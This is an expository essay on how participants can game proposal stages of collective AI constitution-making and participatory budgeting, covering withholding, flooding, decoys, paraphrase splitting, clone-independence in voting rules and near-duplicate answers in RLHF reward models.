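In 1934 Oregon's Republicans chose Joe Dunne as their candidate for governor. Peter Zimmerman, who had narrowly lost the primary, then ran as an independent. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes, against 95,519 for Zimmerman and 86,923 for Dunne. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) uses this election to introduce the problem of similar candidates who keep each other from winning. If Zimmerman had stayed out and his supporters had still voted, Dunne would have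 needed about two thirds of them to win. Zimmerman's candidacy may therefore have changed who won, even if everyone voted sincerely.

Voting theorists call the decision whether to run strategic candidacy. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, proved that careful design of the voting rule cannot make it irrelevant. Their theorem covers elections with one winner, at least three potential candidates and voters who rank them. It uses two conditions:

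- **Unanimity.** If all voters rank the same candidate first among those running, that candidate wins.
- **Candidate stability.** If everyone runs, no loser can change the winner by withdrawing.

Only dictatorial rules meet both conditions. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (1998) prove this in a draft with the same title. Their proof starts with elections in which all voters put the same three candidates at the top. In these elections, the two conditions force the rule to choose as if it followed a single consistent ranking. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about combining rankings, then implies that one voter dictates. The rest of the proof shows that the same voter dictates in all other elections.

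Strategic candidacy can leave every voter worse off. In an example from the draft, three voters compare candidates two at a time, eliminate the loser of each comparison and think ahead about later rounds. All three prefer *d* to *a*, but *a* can win because *d* stays out. With some voting orders, *d*'s running would only help *c* win, and *d* may like *c* even less than *a*.

The people who propose statements have preferences about which ones are chosen. Dutta and colleagues mention a 1978 paper by Dutta and Pattanaik in which people sponsor options before voting on them. The sponsors sometimes do better by not proposing their favourites.

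The 2001 theorem does not apply directly to a constitution, which has many winners and usually comes from yes/no votes. If participants judge each statement without regard to the others, withdrawing a losing statement under top-*k* approval leaves all the other counts unchanged, and the same statements win. Withdrawing a winning statement frees space on the list, and whether the statement's author can benefit depends on how much space it took up.

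### Project submission games

*Project Submission Games in Participatory Budgeting* (Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of choice in participatory budgeting, where residents propose projects and vote on which ones their city should fund.

Only the proposers are players in the game. Each has a set of possible projects and submits one or more of them. Each voter approves a fixed set of projects. A voting rule picks the winners, and a proposer's payoff is the total cost of her funded projects. The game is in equilibrium if no proposer can increase her payoff by changing only her own submissions. The theory assumes that proposers know exactly who approves each project, and that a voter's opinion of a project does not depend on what else is on the ballot.

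In the paper's main example, a city has €75,000 to spend. A group called TREE wants parks, and a group called BIKE wants cycle paths.

| Project | Cost | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| TREE 1 | €50,000 | 6,000 |
| TREE 2 | €30,000 | 5,000 |
| BIKE 1 | €10,000 | 4,000 |
| TREE 3 | €30,000 | 3,000 |
| BIKE 2 | €7,000 | 2,000 |
| BIKE 3 | €7,000 | 1,000 |

The city goes through the submitted projects from most to least popular and funds each one that it can still afford.

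| Submissions | Funded projects | TREE receives | BIKE receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups submit everything | TREE 1; BIKE 1, 2 and 3 | €50,000 | €24,000 |
| TREE withholds TREE 1 | TREE 2 and 3; BIKE 1 | €60,000 | €10,000 |
| BIKE also withholds BIKE 1 | TREE 2 and 3; BIKE 2 and 3 | €60,000 | €14,000 |

If TREE submits its most popular project, the city cannot afford either of its other two. If TREE withholds that project, it gets both of the others and €10,000 more. BIKE then does better by withholding its own most popular project, because this leaves enough money for its two smaller ones. Now neither group can do better by changing what it submits, so the game is in equilibrium.

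The city spends €74,000 at both the start and the end, but the voters have lost two of their three favourite projects. If a voter's benefit is the amount spent on projects she approves, the total benefit has fallen by 28%.

### When flooding is rational

The opposite advice holds if every item takes up one place and the most approved items win. Faliszewski and colleagues show that submitting everything is then a dominant strategy, meaning that it is at least as good as any alternative whatever the other proposers do. Withholding a statement that would have lost changes nothing, and withholding one that would have won frees only one place, which at best goes to another of the proposer's own statements. If there is no limit on proposals, it is therefore rational to submit as many statements as possible.

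This incentive is weak for statements that have no chance of winning, since submitting them does neither harm nor good. If submitting took even a little time or effort, that would be a reason not to bother. *New Results on Equilibria in Strategic Candidacy* (2013) mentions a similar model of elections with "lazy" candidates, who receive a small penalty for running.

Flooding can backfire under a proportional rule, even if all statements take up the same space. Suppose 17 people fill two places using sequential proportional approval voting, in which a ballot counts half once a statement on it has won. One proposer has three statements about privacy. Twelve people approve of "protect privacy". Six of them also approve of "never store conversations", and the other six also approve of "never identify people in photos". The remaining five people approve only of a rival's statement, "be brief".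 If the proposer submits all three statements, "protect privacy" wins the first place with 12 votes. The other two privacy statements then count for only three votes each, so "be brief" wins the second place with five. If the proposer submits only the two narrower statements, they win both places with six votes each.

If the proposer submits all three statements, "protect privacy" wins the first place. The twelve ballots supporting it then count half, so "be brief" beats each of her other statements 5 to 3 and takes the second. If she withholds "protect privacy", her other two statements have six votes each and take both places, so she gains a place by withholding the statement that most people supported. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that under several proportional rules, the game may have no equilibrium, even if all items cost the same.

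Withholding a statement can also benefit the person who thought of it under top-*k* approval, if people do not judge each statement separately. Rey, Endriss and de Haan (2020), in *Shortlisting Rules and Incentives in an End-to-End Model for Participatory Budgeting*, assume that voters approve only their favourites among the available projects. In one of their examples, five people choose three projects of equal cost, and each approves three. All five have the same favourite, but only one of them has thought of it. If she proposes it, it wins, along with two projects that she does not much like. If she withholds it, the other four each have room on their ballots for their fourth choice. Two of them add her second choice, and the other two add her third. Both now win, so she gets two of her top three instead of one.

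Polis lets participants agree with as many statements as they like, so this tactic would work there only if people compared statements anyway. Someone who has just read a clear statement about privacy may be less inclined to agree with a clumsy one. Nobody has measured this effect in a constitution process.

Rey and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem. Suppose the organisers shortlist enough proposals to use the whole budget whenever possible, and the final vote never leaves enough money unspent to fund another shortlisted project. If people can propose only ideas they have thought of themselves, someone will sometimes gain by withholding one. The proof needs only two people, two ideas and one place. Each person has thought of one idea but would prefer the other person's, so the person whose idea would win does better by not proposing it. This isn't sinister, so the theorem partly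 reflects a very broad definition of manipulation.

If people can submit each other's ideas as well as their own, some will withhold an idea only when this cannot backfire. They have no reason to withhold anything if every proposal goes to the vote and the voting rule adopts any affordable set of projects that all voters but one agree on. Withholding is therefore mainly a tactic for people who can predict the votes. Research on proposals is still thin. In their survey of the field, *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting*, Rey and Maly (2023) knew of only one formal study that looked beyond the voting stage, the one by Rey, Endriss and de Haan.

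### Limits on principles, words and ideas

These papers do not discuss AI constitutions, so applying them here is an inference. If organisers accept a fixed number of principles and choose the most approved, each principle takes up one place and participants have a reason to flood the process with proposals. If organisers limit the number of words instead, a long principle can keep out two shorter ones, and a participant may benefit from withholding it.

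The example with TREE and BIKE also works with words. Dividing the amounts by 100 gives a constitution with a 750-word limit. TREE's most popular principle is 500 words long and keeps out two of its others, which are 300 words each. If TREE withholds the long principle, it gets two principles into the constitution instead of one. The number of principles matters in Constitutional AI because each comparison uses one randomly drawn principle, regardless of its length.

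A word limit can also create a contest in which, whatever people submit, someone would gain by changing their submission. Faliszewski and colleagues give a small example, converted here from money to words. The limit is 140 words. Ann has statements of 50, 40 and 20 words, and Ben has statements of 60, 40 and 40 words. Everyone approves of all six, so ties are broken by a fixed order, with Ann's longest statement first, then Ben's three, then Ann's other two. Neither can lose by submitting their two shorter statements, so each only has to decide whether to submit the longest. The table shows how many words Ann and Ben get into the constitution.

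| | Ben submits his longest | Ben withholds his longest |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann submits her longest** | Ann 70, Ben 60 | Ann 50, Ben 80 |
| **Ann withholds her longest** | Ann 0, Ben 140 | Ann 60, Ben 80 |

In each of the four cases, one of the two would do better by switching, so the result depends on who correctly guesses the other's plan.

Collective Constitutional AI limited the list to 95 ideas, although Huang and colleagues mention that they could instead have matched the number of principles in Anthropic's own list. A statement containing three ideas used up three of the 95, so a participant could in theory have gained by withholding it. The gain would have been small in practice. Polis limits statements to 140 characters, which leaves little room for several ideas, and the freed space would have gone to the next statements in the ranking, which the same person would rarely have written.

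Flooding was the more realistic tactic, but there is little sign of it. The 1,127 submissions average just over one per participant, although a few people could have written many of them. Moderators then removed about three quarters of the submissions. In other Polis conversations, most people submit nothing. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) found that only about 16% of participants in 119 conversations had written a statement. A small minority therefore supplies most of the participants' ideas, and a few determined people could make up a large part of that minority.

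### Tests on real budget votes

To find out how often withholding projects helps a proposer, Faliszewski and colleagues used data from 187 real participatory budgeting elections with up to ten projects each. They divided the projects at random among two to five imaginary proposers and checked whether submitting everything was an equilibrium. If it was not, they let the proposers repeatedly switch to their best responses, and if the switching did not settle down, they searched all combinations of submissions. This produced 677 games for the rule in the TREE and BIKE example. The table shows the outcomes in rounded percentages.

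| Proposers | Submitting everything is an equilibrium | Only other equilibria | No equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 71% | 26% | 3% |
| Three | 82% | 15% | 4% |
| Four | 87% | 11% | 2% |
| Five | 93% | 6% | 1% |

An equilibrium existed in 97% of the games, and in 82% it was an equilibrium for everyone to submit everything. With two proposers, at least one could gain by withholding in 29% of games. With five, this fell to 7%, probably because each had just one or two projects. So withholding is mostly a tactic for large, organised proposers. Equilibria were about as common under two proportional rules, existing in 96% of games under Phragmén's rule and in more than 99% under the method of equal shares.

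Strategic proposing left voters worse off under the popularity rule, which cities use most, but could benefit them under Phragmén's rule. For games in which submitting everything was not an equilibrium, Faliszewski and colleagues compared the equilibrium they found with the result of full submission. Under the popularity rule, the number of voters who approved at least one winning project was 16% to 18% lower on average in equilibrium. The total amount spent on projects that voters approved, counted once for each approving voter, was 3% to 8% lower. Under Phragmén's rule, that total was higher in equilibrium, and the number of voters who approved at least one winning project barely changed.

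Real proposers do not know everyone's votes, but they might have a poll. In another experiment, the researchers showed the proposers only a random sample of the ballots, worked out an equilibrium from the sample and applied it to the full election. Under the popularity rule with a 10% sample, the most affected proposer's payoff differed from her payoff in the full-information equilibrium by an average of 7% to 16%. Even with a 1% sample, the average difference was between 11% and 21%. The difference was larger under Phragmén's rule, at 48% for two proposers and a 1% sample.

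For an exercise with 1,000 participants, a 10% sample would be a poll of about 100 people. However, the experiment may make polls look more useful than they are, because in most of the games the best advice was to submit everything, which proposers could do without a poll. The comparison with constitutions is also loose because the elections had at most ten projects instead of hundreds of statements, the random combinations of projects did not match what real proposers owned, and city projects differ in cost far more than short statements differ in length.

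### Early and late statements

In these models, every voter considers every item. On Polis, people see one statement at a time and stop when they like. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) cites a Taiwanese discussion of ride-sharing with 197 comments, in which the average participant voted on fewer than 11. In Gelauff's data, the median participant responded to about 15% of the available statements in conversations that admitted many new ones. Fewer than one in ten participants came back for a second session, so most people who have already voted will never see a statement added later.

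If a statement in Collective Constitutional AI had appeared after 80% of participants had finished, only the remaining 200 people could have voted on it. If each of them had voted on 34 of the 275 statements at random, it would have received about 25 votes, compared with an average of 139.

With so few votes, luck matters more. The next table shows the chance that a statement would have passed the cut-off of 0.723, assuming two opinion groups and randomly chosen voters. The last column includes the Computational Democracy Project's adjustment for small numbers of votes.

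| True agreement in each group | 70 votes per group | 10 votes per group | 10 votes per group, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, which should pass | 96% | 68% | 39% |
| 80%, which should fail | 5% | 21% | 7% |

Without the adjustment, submitting late hurts good statements and helps mediocre ones, so a participant with a moderately popular idea might wait until near the end and hope for a lucky score. The adjustment removes most of this incentive but makes it even harder for a good late idea to pass. With the adjustment, if both groups cast the same number of votes on a statement, it needs at least five votes from each to pass, even if everyone agrees.

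Early voters have a different disadvantage, because they choose from a smaller pool. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) describes this problem for platforms that show voters a selection of arguments. In its simulations, the share of relevant arguments that voters saw varied about five times as much among voters in the same run as it did from run to run.

Polis partly makes up for a late start by favouring new statements. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* explains that the software also favours statements that may foster consensus or that help to predict where people stand, and shows those that many people pass on less often. Gelauff worked out the formula from the source code:

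priority = [(1 − *p*) × (*E* + 1) × *a* × (1 + 8 × 2^(−*S*/5))]²

Here *S* is the number of votes so far, *a* and *p* are the shares of "agree" and "pass" votes after the same kind of adjustment, and *E* measures how strongly the statement separates participants. The chance that a statement comes up next is proportional to its priority. The last factor inside the square brackets is the bonus for new statements, which starts at 9 and falls to 5 after five votes and 3 after ten.

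The first few votes can strongly affect how many people see a statement. If the first four people all pass on it, its priority is 625 times lower than if they had all agreed and 25 times lower than if they had all disagreed, other things being equal. A few allies who vote early could therefore hide a rival's statement from most other participants by clicking "pass", or keep a friend's statement in view by agreeing with it. Greater visibility brings more votes but not necessarily a better score. However, a statement that few people see has little chance to recover from a bad start.

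In theory, the formula allows this attack, but nobody has reported it in practice. Gelauff found that Polis showed all statements with equal probability, instead of using the formula, until January 2018, and a bug made it do so again from March 2025 to July 2026. Collective Constitutional AI ran between these periods, so it probably used the formula, unless the organisers' modified version of Polis changed it.

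Passes have the same effect when voters have no strategic motive. The Computational Democracy Project treats passes as a sign that a statement may be unclear or irrelevant, but acknowledges a debate about whether technical language also leads people to pass when voting on expert opinions. A precise statement about model behaviour could therefore disappear even if nobody is trying to manipulate the process.

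If organisers decide in advance which statements to show to whom, voters can't influence what others see. Halpern and colleagues mention this advantage, but prove that the approach can require an impractical number of voters. To guarantee that every sufficiently large like-minded group approves of at least one statement on the list, the number of voters may have to grow at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. Their own method therefore uses earlier votes to choose what to show next, as Polis does.

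### Decoys and shifting opinion groups

A decoy is a statement that someone submits for its effect on other statements, without caring whether it wins. Decoys can work in elections with one winner, where a losing candidate can change the result. Under top-*k* approval, a losing decoy has no effect if everyone votes on every statement and judges each one separately. On Polis, a decoy might still work by taking up attention or changing the opinion groups.

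Decoy statements could spread participants' votes more thinly. Gelauff found that participants cast only about 2% more votes when a conversation had 10% more statements. If this relationship also held for larger changes, doubling the number of statements would reduce the votes on each by about 43%. In Collective Constitutional AI, the average would have fallen from 139 votes per statement to about 79, making every score less reliable. However, this is only a correlation across conversations, and the decoys would first have to get past the moderators.

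The opinion groups matter because the group-aware consensus score multiplies the agreement rates of all groups. Suppose 95% of group A and 80% of group B agree with statement *x*, while 85% of each group agree with statement *y*. Then *x* scores 0.76 and ranks above *y*, which scores 0.72. Now suppose somebody submits a divisive statement that leads the software to split group B in half. If 95% of one half and 65% of the other agree with *x*, its score falls to 0.59. If *y* still has 85% agreement in every group, it scores 0.61 and overtakes *x*, although nobody has changed a vote on either statement.

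The groups are known to be fragile. Polis updates them throughout a conversation, and each update starts from the previous grouping, so the order of events affects the result. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups in 112 conversations from the final votes alone and got a different number in 42 of them, usually a higher one. This does not make either number wrong, nor does it show that a participant could steer the groups on purpose. She would have to predict how hundreds of people would vote on her decoy and how the software would respond. People would at least be likely to see a divisive decoy, since Polis shows divisive statements more often, as The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly* explains.

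There is some evidence that people propose statements they disagree with. Polis automatically records authors as agreeing with their own statements, so Gelauff used authors' earlier votes to predict their real opinions. This was possible for 6,980 statements, and authors were predicted to disagree with 18.5% of them. Some of these predictions must be wrong, and some authors may have wanted to see how others would react to an opposing view. It is impossible to tell from the data how many of the statements, if any, were decoys. Gelauff excluded two conversations over concerns about vote integrity, but describes no case of anyone using proposals to manipulate the groups.

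## Splitting one principle into several

A proposer with only one popular idea can submit it several times in different words, which takes little effort on Polis. The idea may then fill several places on the list and displace other ideas. Because Constitutional AI draws principles from the list at random, an idea that appears more often also has more influence on training.

### More places on the list

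Suppose 100 people choose ten principles from ten statements about privacy and ten about free speech. Sixty people care about privacy and 40 about free speech, and everyone approves only of statements on the subject they care about. Under top-*k* approval, every privacy statement gets 60 approvals and every free-speech statement gets 40, so all ten principles are about privacy. *Participatory Budgeting with Cumulative Votes* (Skowron, Szufa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with the same numbers in which voters divide points among projects, and the larger group again wins everything.

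If the larger group had submitted only "protect privacy", it would have won one place and free speech would have won the other nine. Adding nine paraphrases therefore raises the group's share from one place to ten. A paraphrase can lose 19 of the 60 supporters and still beat every free-speech statement with 41 approvals. The 60 supporters don't have to coordinate, since one proposer can write all ten versions and the others only have to vote honestly.

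Group-aware consensus would prevent this takeover if the software put the two sides in different opinion groups, because a statement scores close to zero if one group rejects it. But it doesn't protect against ten versions of an idea that both groups like.

The Method of Equal Shares is a proportional rule that limits what a group can gain by splitting. It gives each voter an equal part of an imaginary budget, which supporters of a statement can pool to buy it a place. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) describes the version for elections in which every place costs the same. With *n* voters, *k* places and a price of 1 per place, it works as follows:

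1. Each voter receives *k*/*n*.
2. For each remaining statement, the method checks whether the supporters can still afford the price together. If so, it divides the price as equally as possible. Each supporter pays the same amount, ρ, or all the money she has left if that is less than ρ.
3. The statement with the lowest ρ wins a place, and its supporters pay for it.
4. The method repeats steps 2 and 3 until no remaining statement is affordable.

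In symbols, if *b*ᵢ is the money that voter *i* has left, ρ is the solution of

Σ min(ρ, *b*ᵢ) = 1,

where the sum runs over the statement's supporters.

In the example, each person starts with a budget of 10/100 = 0.1, so the privacy supporters have 6 between them and the free-speech supporters have 4. A privacy statement costs each supporter 1/60, or about 0.017, and a free-speech statement costs each supporter 1/40, or 0.025, so the method selects privacy statements first. After six of them, the privacy supporters have no money left, and the free-speech supporters buy four free-speech statements.

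Here, the first six versions of the privacy principle are all worth submitting, but a seventh would gain nothing. If the 60 offer one broad principle, they buy one place and cannot spend the rest of their money. The 40 still buy four places, which leaves five empty. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* describes a second phase for such cases, in which all voters gradually receive more money until the list is full. The table shows how many places privacy wins, followed by how many free speech wins.

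| Statements submitted | Top-*k* approval | Equal Shares, first phase | Equal Shares, full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 privacy, 10 free speech | 10 and 0 | 6 and 4 | 6 and 4 |
| 6 privacy, 10 free speech | 6 and 4 | 6 and 4 | 6 and 4 |
| 1 privacy, 10 free speech | 1 and 9 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 9 |
| 10 privacy, 1 free speech | 10 and 0 | 6 and 1 | 9 and 1 |

According to *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023), a coalition under Equal Shares can never have more power than its fair share of the budget. The last row shows that this holds only for the first phase. When the free-speech supporters have only one statement, the privacy supporters fill the remaining places, and extra paraphrases help again.

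*Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) reports that Equal Shares spends on average only 45% of the budget in real participatory budgeting elections. Cities therefore need a way to spend more of the budget, such as raising everyone's starting budget slightly and running the method again until the result would exceed the actual budget. The figure for a constitution could be quite different, because statements, unlike city projects, all have the same price.

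Other proportional rules set different limits. Sequential proportional approval voting also gives the two groups six and four places, and the new rules that Skowron and colleagues propose give the larger group six. Smoothed Nash welfare, another method with a reputation for proportionality, gives the larger group eight. It adds a constant to each voter's benefit, then chooses the list that maximises the product of the results.

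Collective Constitutional AI limits the number of ideas instead of the number of statements. If a repeated idea counts only once toward such a limit, ten versions of it don't displace other ideas, but they can still give the idea more weight in training.

### More weight in training

If training draws principles with equal probability, an idea that appears once in a list of 50 governs 2% of the comparisons. Splitting it into five versions lengthens the list to 54 and raises the idea's share to 5/54, or about 9.3%. The share of every other principle falls from 2% to 1.85%. In general, *m* versions of an idea alongside *r* other principles govern *m*/(*m* + *r*) of the comparisons.

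In the first stage of training, repetition also raises the chance that the idea guides at least one of an answer's four rewrites, from about 8% to 32%.

Collective Constitutional AI had 13 statements on honesty and accuracy. If all 13 had stayed on the list beside 74 other principles, they would have been used for 15% of the comparisons, compared with 1.3% for a single principle in a list of 75.

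A principle can govern a comparison without affecting the model much. For many prompts, neither answer is more honest, so a principle about honesty does little to help the feedback model choose between them. Collective Constitutional AI offers no evidence on how much repetition changes a model's behaviour, because the organisers merged the duplicates before training.

The calculation also depends on drawing every principle with equal probability. A developer could instead draw an idea first and then one of its wordings, in which case the five versions would share the original 2%. The calculation applies only to constitutions that are lists, not to the long texts that Anthropic and OpenAI now use. An idea that appears five times in such a text may well have more influence than one that appears once, but there is no simple formula for how much.

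### Splitting when the limit is on words

If organisers limit the total number of words, splitting a principle need not take space from other ideas, because three principles of 100 words use as much of the limit as one of 300. But if training still draws whole principles with equal probability, it will draw from the three nearly three times as often as it would have drawn the long one.

Researchers on participatory budgeting have studied this kind of split, in which the total cost stays the same. Faliszewski and Talmon (2018), in *A Framework for Approval-based Budgeting Methods*, give the example of a school renovation, which a proposer can submit as one project or as separate projects for painting the interior, painting the exterior and buying furniture. They define two properties that a voting rule may have:

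- **Splitting monotonicity.** If a winning project is split into parts with the same total cost and the same supporters, at least one part wins.
- **Strong splitting monotonicity.** Under the same conditions, all the parts win.

Eight of the nine rules they examined have the weaker property. Rules that count approvals also have the stronger one, because each part keeps all the supporters of the whole and costs less. The ninth rule, which lacks the weaker property, measures a voter's satisfaction by the money spent on projects they approve of, and repeatedly picks the project that adds the most satisfaction across all voters. Suppose one voter approves of two projects that each cost the entire budget of 3. The projects tie, so either may win. If the proposer of one splits it into three parts costing 1 each, the rule picks the other project, because spending 3 satisfies the voter more than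 spending 1.

Splitting monotonicity is reassuring for a city because a proposer who splits a popular project into parts will not lose all of them. For a constitution with a word limit, the strong version means that a proposer can safely split a popular principle to give it more weight in training. Neither property covers a limit on the number of principles, because each part then counts as a full principle and the parts together use more of the limit than the original did.

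Splitting becomes riskier if voters have a fixed number of points to divide. Skowron and colleagues describe a voter who gives 60% of her points to one project and 40% to another, when the city can afford only one. The first project wins. If its proposer splits it in half, each half gets 30%, and a rule that picks the project with the most points funds the second project instead.

A split can also separate people who supported the whole principle for different reasons. In another of their examples, converted here to words, 200 people choose principles for a constitution of at most 200 words. Principle *p* has 150 words and principle *q* has 151. Fifty people give all their points to *p*, while the other 150 give one third of their points to *p* and two thirds to *q*. Under one of the proposed rules, *p* wins. But if its author splits *p* into a 51-word part that only the 50 support and a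 99-word part that only the 150 support, the rule picks *q*, and neither part fits into the remaining 49 words. Three of the six rules for dividing points have splitting monotonicity. This one does not, although Skowron and colleagues recommend it for its other properties.

### Clones and vote-splitting

Extra versions of an idea compete for votes when each voter has only one vote, but not when people can approve as many statements as they like. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2011), in *Cloning in Elections*, retell a story from the economist Nicolaus Tideman, who ran for class treasurer at the age of 12 against a girl named Michelle. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If Charlotte's supporters had all voted for Michelle, she would have beaten him 23 to 13.

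Similar options can also help each other. Elkind and colleagues imagine a website where visitors vote for their two favourite cameras. Sixty per cent prefer Sony to Nikon and Nikon to Kodak, and the rest have the opposite order. Everyone votes for Nikon, so Nikon wins. If the list contains two similar Sony models, those 60% vote for both, and a Sony wins.

In 1987 Tideman defined such options, called clones, as options that every voter ranks next to each other, although voters may disagree about their order. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether one of the clones wins, or which other option wins. Clones may have nothing in common except where voters rank them. Berker and colleagues point out that two extremists from opposite ends of politics are clones if every voter puts both at the bottom.

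Elkind and colleagues worked out when cloning can change the winner under several common voting rules, and Berker and colleagues analysed rules that resist it. The table compares some of these rules.

| Rule | How it picks a winner | What clones can do |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | Clones of the stronger rivals can let any option win that at least one voter ranks first |
| Veto | Fewest last places | Enough clones of a losing option always make one of them win |
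| Borda count | One point for every option ranked below it on each ballot | Cloning can help any option win, unless all voters prefer the same rival to it |
| Instant-runoff voting | Repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places | They can change only which clone wins |
| Schulze method | Compares options in pairs, directly and through chains of other options | They can change only which clone wins |
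| Ranked Pairs, with one voter's ranking used to break ties | Accepts pairwise victories from largest to smallest, skipping any that would create a cycle | They cannot change the winner, except to a clone that the rule itself ranks higher |

For plurality and Borda, success depends on how voters order the clones. Under plurality, the manipulator can make success as close to certain as she wants by adding enough clones, even if voters order them at random. Other attacks are possible but very unlikely to work. Under maximin, which judges each option by its worst pairwise result, cloning a rival works only if voters order the clones in a particular circular pattern. When Elkind and colleagues simulated five voters ranking 20 clones at random, the extreme form of this pattern appeared once in a million trials.

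Under the Borda count, a manipulator can help one of the two main competitors by cloning a third option. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, three voters rank four options in the order *a*, *c*, *b*, *d*, and a fourth voter ranks them *d*, *c*, *b*, *a*. Option *a* wins with 9 points to 8 for *c*. If someone replaces *b* with three clones, *c* wins with 16 points to 15, however the voters order the clones, because the fourth voter places all three between *c* and *a*, which gives *c* two extra points over *a*.

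A rule that is independent of clones may still choose the wrong clone. This example is adapted from Berker and colleagues, with principles in place of candidates. Twelve people are choosing one principle, and two of the proposals are versions of a privacy principle.

| Voters | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Privacy, version 1 | Privacy, version 2 | Free speech | Brevity |
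| 2 | Privacy, version 2 | Privacy, version 1 | Free speech | Brevity |
| 4 | Free speech | Brevity | Privacy, version 2 | Privacy, version 1 |
| 3 | Brevity | Privacy, version 2 | Privacy, version 1 | Free speech |

Under plurality voting, free speech wins with four votes, although a single version of privacy would have won with five. Instant-runoff voting avoids this by eliminating version 2 and transferring its two votes to version 1. Version 1 then wins, even though nine of the 12 people prefer version 2 to version 1.

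Composition consistency is a stronger property that rules out this result. It requires a rule to produce the same outcome as a two-step procedure that first treats each set of clones as a single option, then applies the same rule within the winning set. In the example, privacy would win the first step and version 2 the second. This matters for a constitution because the feedback model relies on a principle's exact wording. If a rule is only independent of clones, a proposer could add a slanted version of a popular principle, and it could win even though most people prefer the original.

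Most rules known to be independent of clones, including instant-runoff voting and the Schulze method, are not composition-consistent. Berker and colleagues show how to make any rule that treats all options equally composition-consistent, by applying the two steps repeatedly to sets of clones within sets of clones. The conversion keeps many useful properties but can destroy others. For example, moving a winner up in some voters' rankings can make it lose if the change also alters which options are clones.

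These results are about rankings with one winner, whereas a constitution normally has many principles and is chosen by yes/no votes. *COWPEA (Candidates Optimally Weighted in Proportional Election using Approval voting)* (2023) adapts independence of clones to that case by treating options as clones if exactly the same people approve of them. Cloning should then neither help nor harm a group, unless the group had too few candidates to fill its proportional share. Top-*k* approval fails this test. Equal Shares satisfies it in the example with 100 people, because the larger group gains from having six versions instead of one but gains nothing more from having ten.

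Proportionality alone does not prevent vote-splitting when voters rank candidates. *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections* (2024) analysed 999 Scottish local elections and found no strong link between whether a rule is proportional and how prone it is to vote-splitting. The way tied rankings are counted also matters. Instant-runoff voting can count a ballot fully for each of its tied top options or divide it among them. *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences* (2024) proves that only the first version is independent of clones.

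### Why paraphrases are rarely exact clones

Independence of clones applies only if every voter ranks the options next to each other. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, looked for exact clones in 1,070 Scottish local elections and found none, although parties often ran several candidates. Even for the closest pair of candidates in each election, an average of 24% of voters ranked another candidate between them. Exact clones appeared in 22 of 48 figure skating competitions, but these competitions had only seven to nine judges, who tended to agree.

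Paraphrased principles have the same difficulty. "Protect privacy" and "never reveal personal information" overlap, but someone who thinks a model should sometimes report a crime may accept the first and reject the second. Even if each of 1,002 participants independently had a 99% chance of treating two versions alike, the chance that all of them would is less than 1 in 20,000.

With near-clones, the guarantees largely disappear. Delemazure proves that with four or more options, instant-runoff voting, Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method can all go wrong however few voters separate the two near-clones. One of his constructions, with 405 voters, shows how this happens under instant-runoff voting:

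| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 100 | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* |
| 100 | *b*, *a*, *c*, *d* |
| 100 | *d*, *a*, *b*, *c* |
| 101 | *c*, *d*, *a*, *b* |
| 2 | *a*, *d*, *b*, *c* |
| 2 | *b*, *d*, *a*, *c* |

All but four voters rank *a* and *b* next to each other. When both are on the ballot, *d* has the fewest first places and is eliminated, and *a* wins. When only one of them is on the ballot, two of those four voters switch to *d*, which survives the first round and wins 203 to 202. The supporters of *a* therefore gain by submitting a second version, even though the rule is meant to prevent such gains.

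Such examples need a very close race. When Delemazure removed near-clones from real elections, the result was less likely to change the closer the pair was to exact clones, especially under rules that are independent of exact clones. He also proves that rules such as Ranked Pairs and Schulze offer a weaker guarantee. If some option beats every other in pairwise comparisons, at least one of the two near-clones can drop out without changing the winner.

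Near-clones are also hard to identify from votes alone on Polis, because people vote on different statements. If each of the 1,002 participants in Collective Constitutional AI had voted on a random 34 of the 275 statements, only about 15 people would have voted on both statements in any given pair, which would have given organisers little evidence of whether the two were near-clones.

Submitting several paraphrases of a principle also raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. With 70 votes per opinion group, a single statement with 80% support had about a 5% chance of passing the cut-off. If a proposer submits five equally popular versions and different people vote on each, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%.

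### Near-duplicate answers in reward learning

Duplicates can also distort training that uses no written principles. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) study how near-duplicate answers affect the reward model, which learns to score answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A near-duplicate might, for example, replace an adjective with a synonym.

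The standard method gives each answer *x* a score *r*(*x*), and assumes that people choose *x* over *y* with probability

*e*^*r*(*x*) / (*e*^*r*(*x*) + *e*^*r*(*y*)).

It then finds the scores that best explain people's choices, with a small penalty for extreme scores. When people have different preferences, this ranks answers by their average win rate against all the answers in the data. That works much like the Borda count and has the same weakness.

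Suppose people prefer answer *b* to *a* 60% of the time, *b* to *c* 60% of the time, and *a* to *c* 75% of the time. If each answer also counts as winning half the time against itself, *b* has an average win rate of 57% and *a* has 55%. Then somebody adds a near-copy of *c*. Because *a* beats *c* more often than *b* does, *a*'s average rises to 60% and *b*'s only to 57.5%. The method now ranks *a* first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

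Procaccia and colleagues propose giving near-duplicate answers less weight. They represent each answer as a point in space, with similar answers close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. In the formula for the best scores, they multiply the term for each comparison by the weights of both answers. If *c* and its copy share the weight that *c* had alone, the averages in the example return to 57% for *b* and 55% for *a*.

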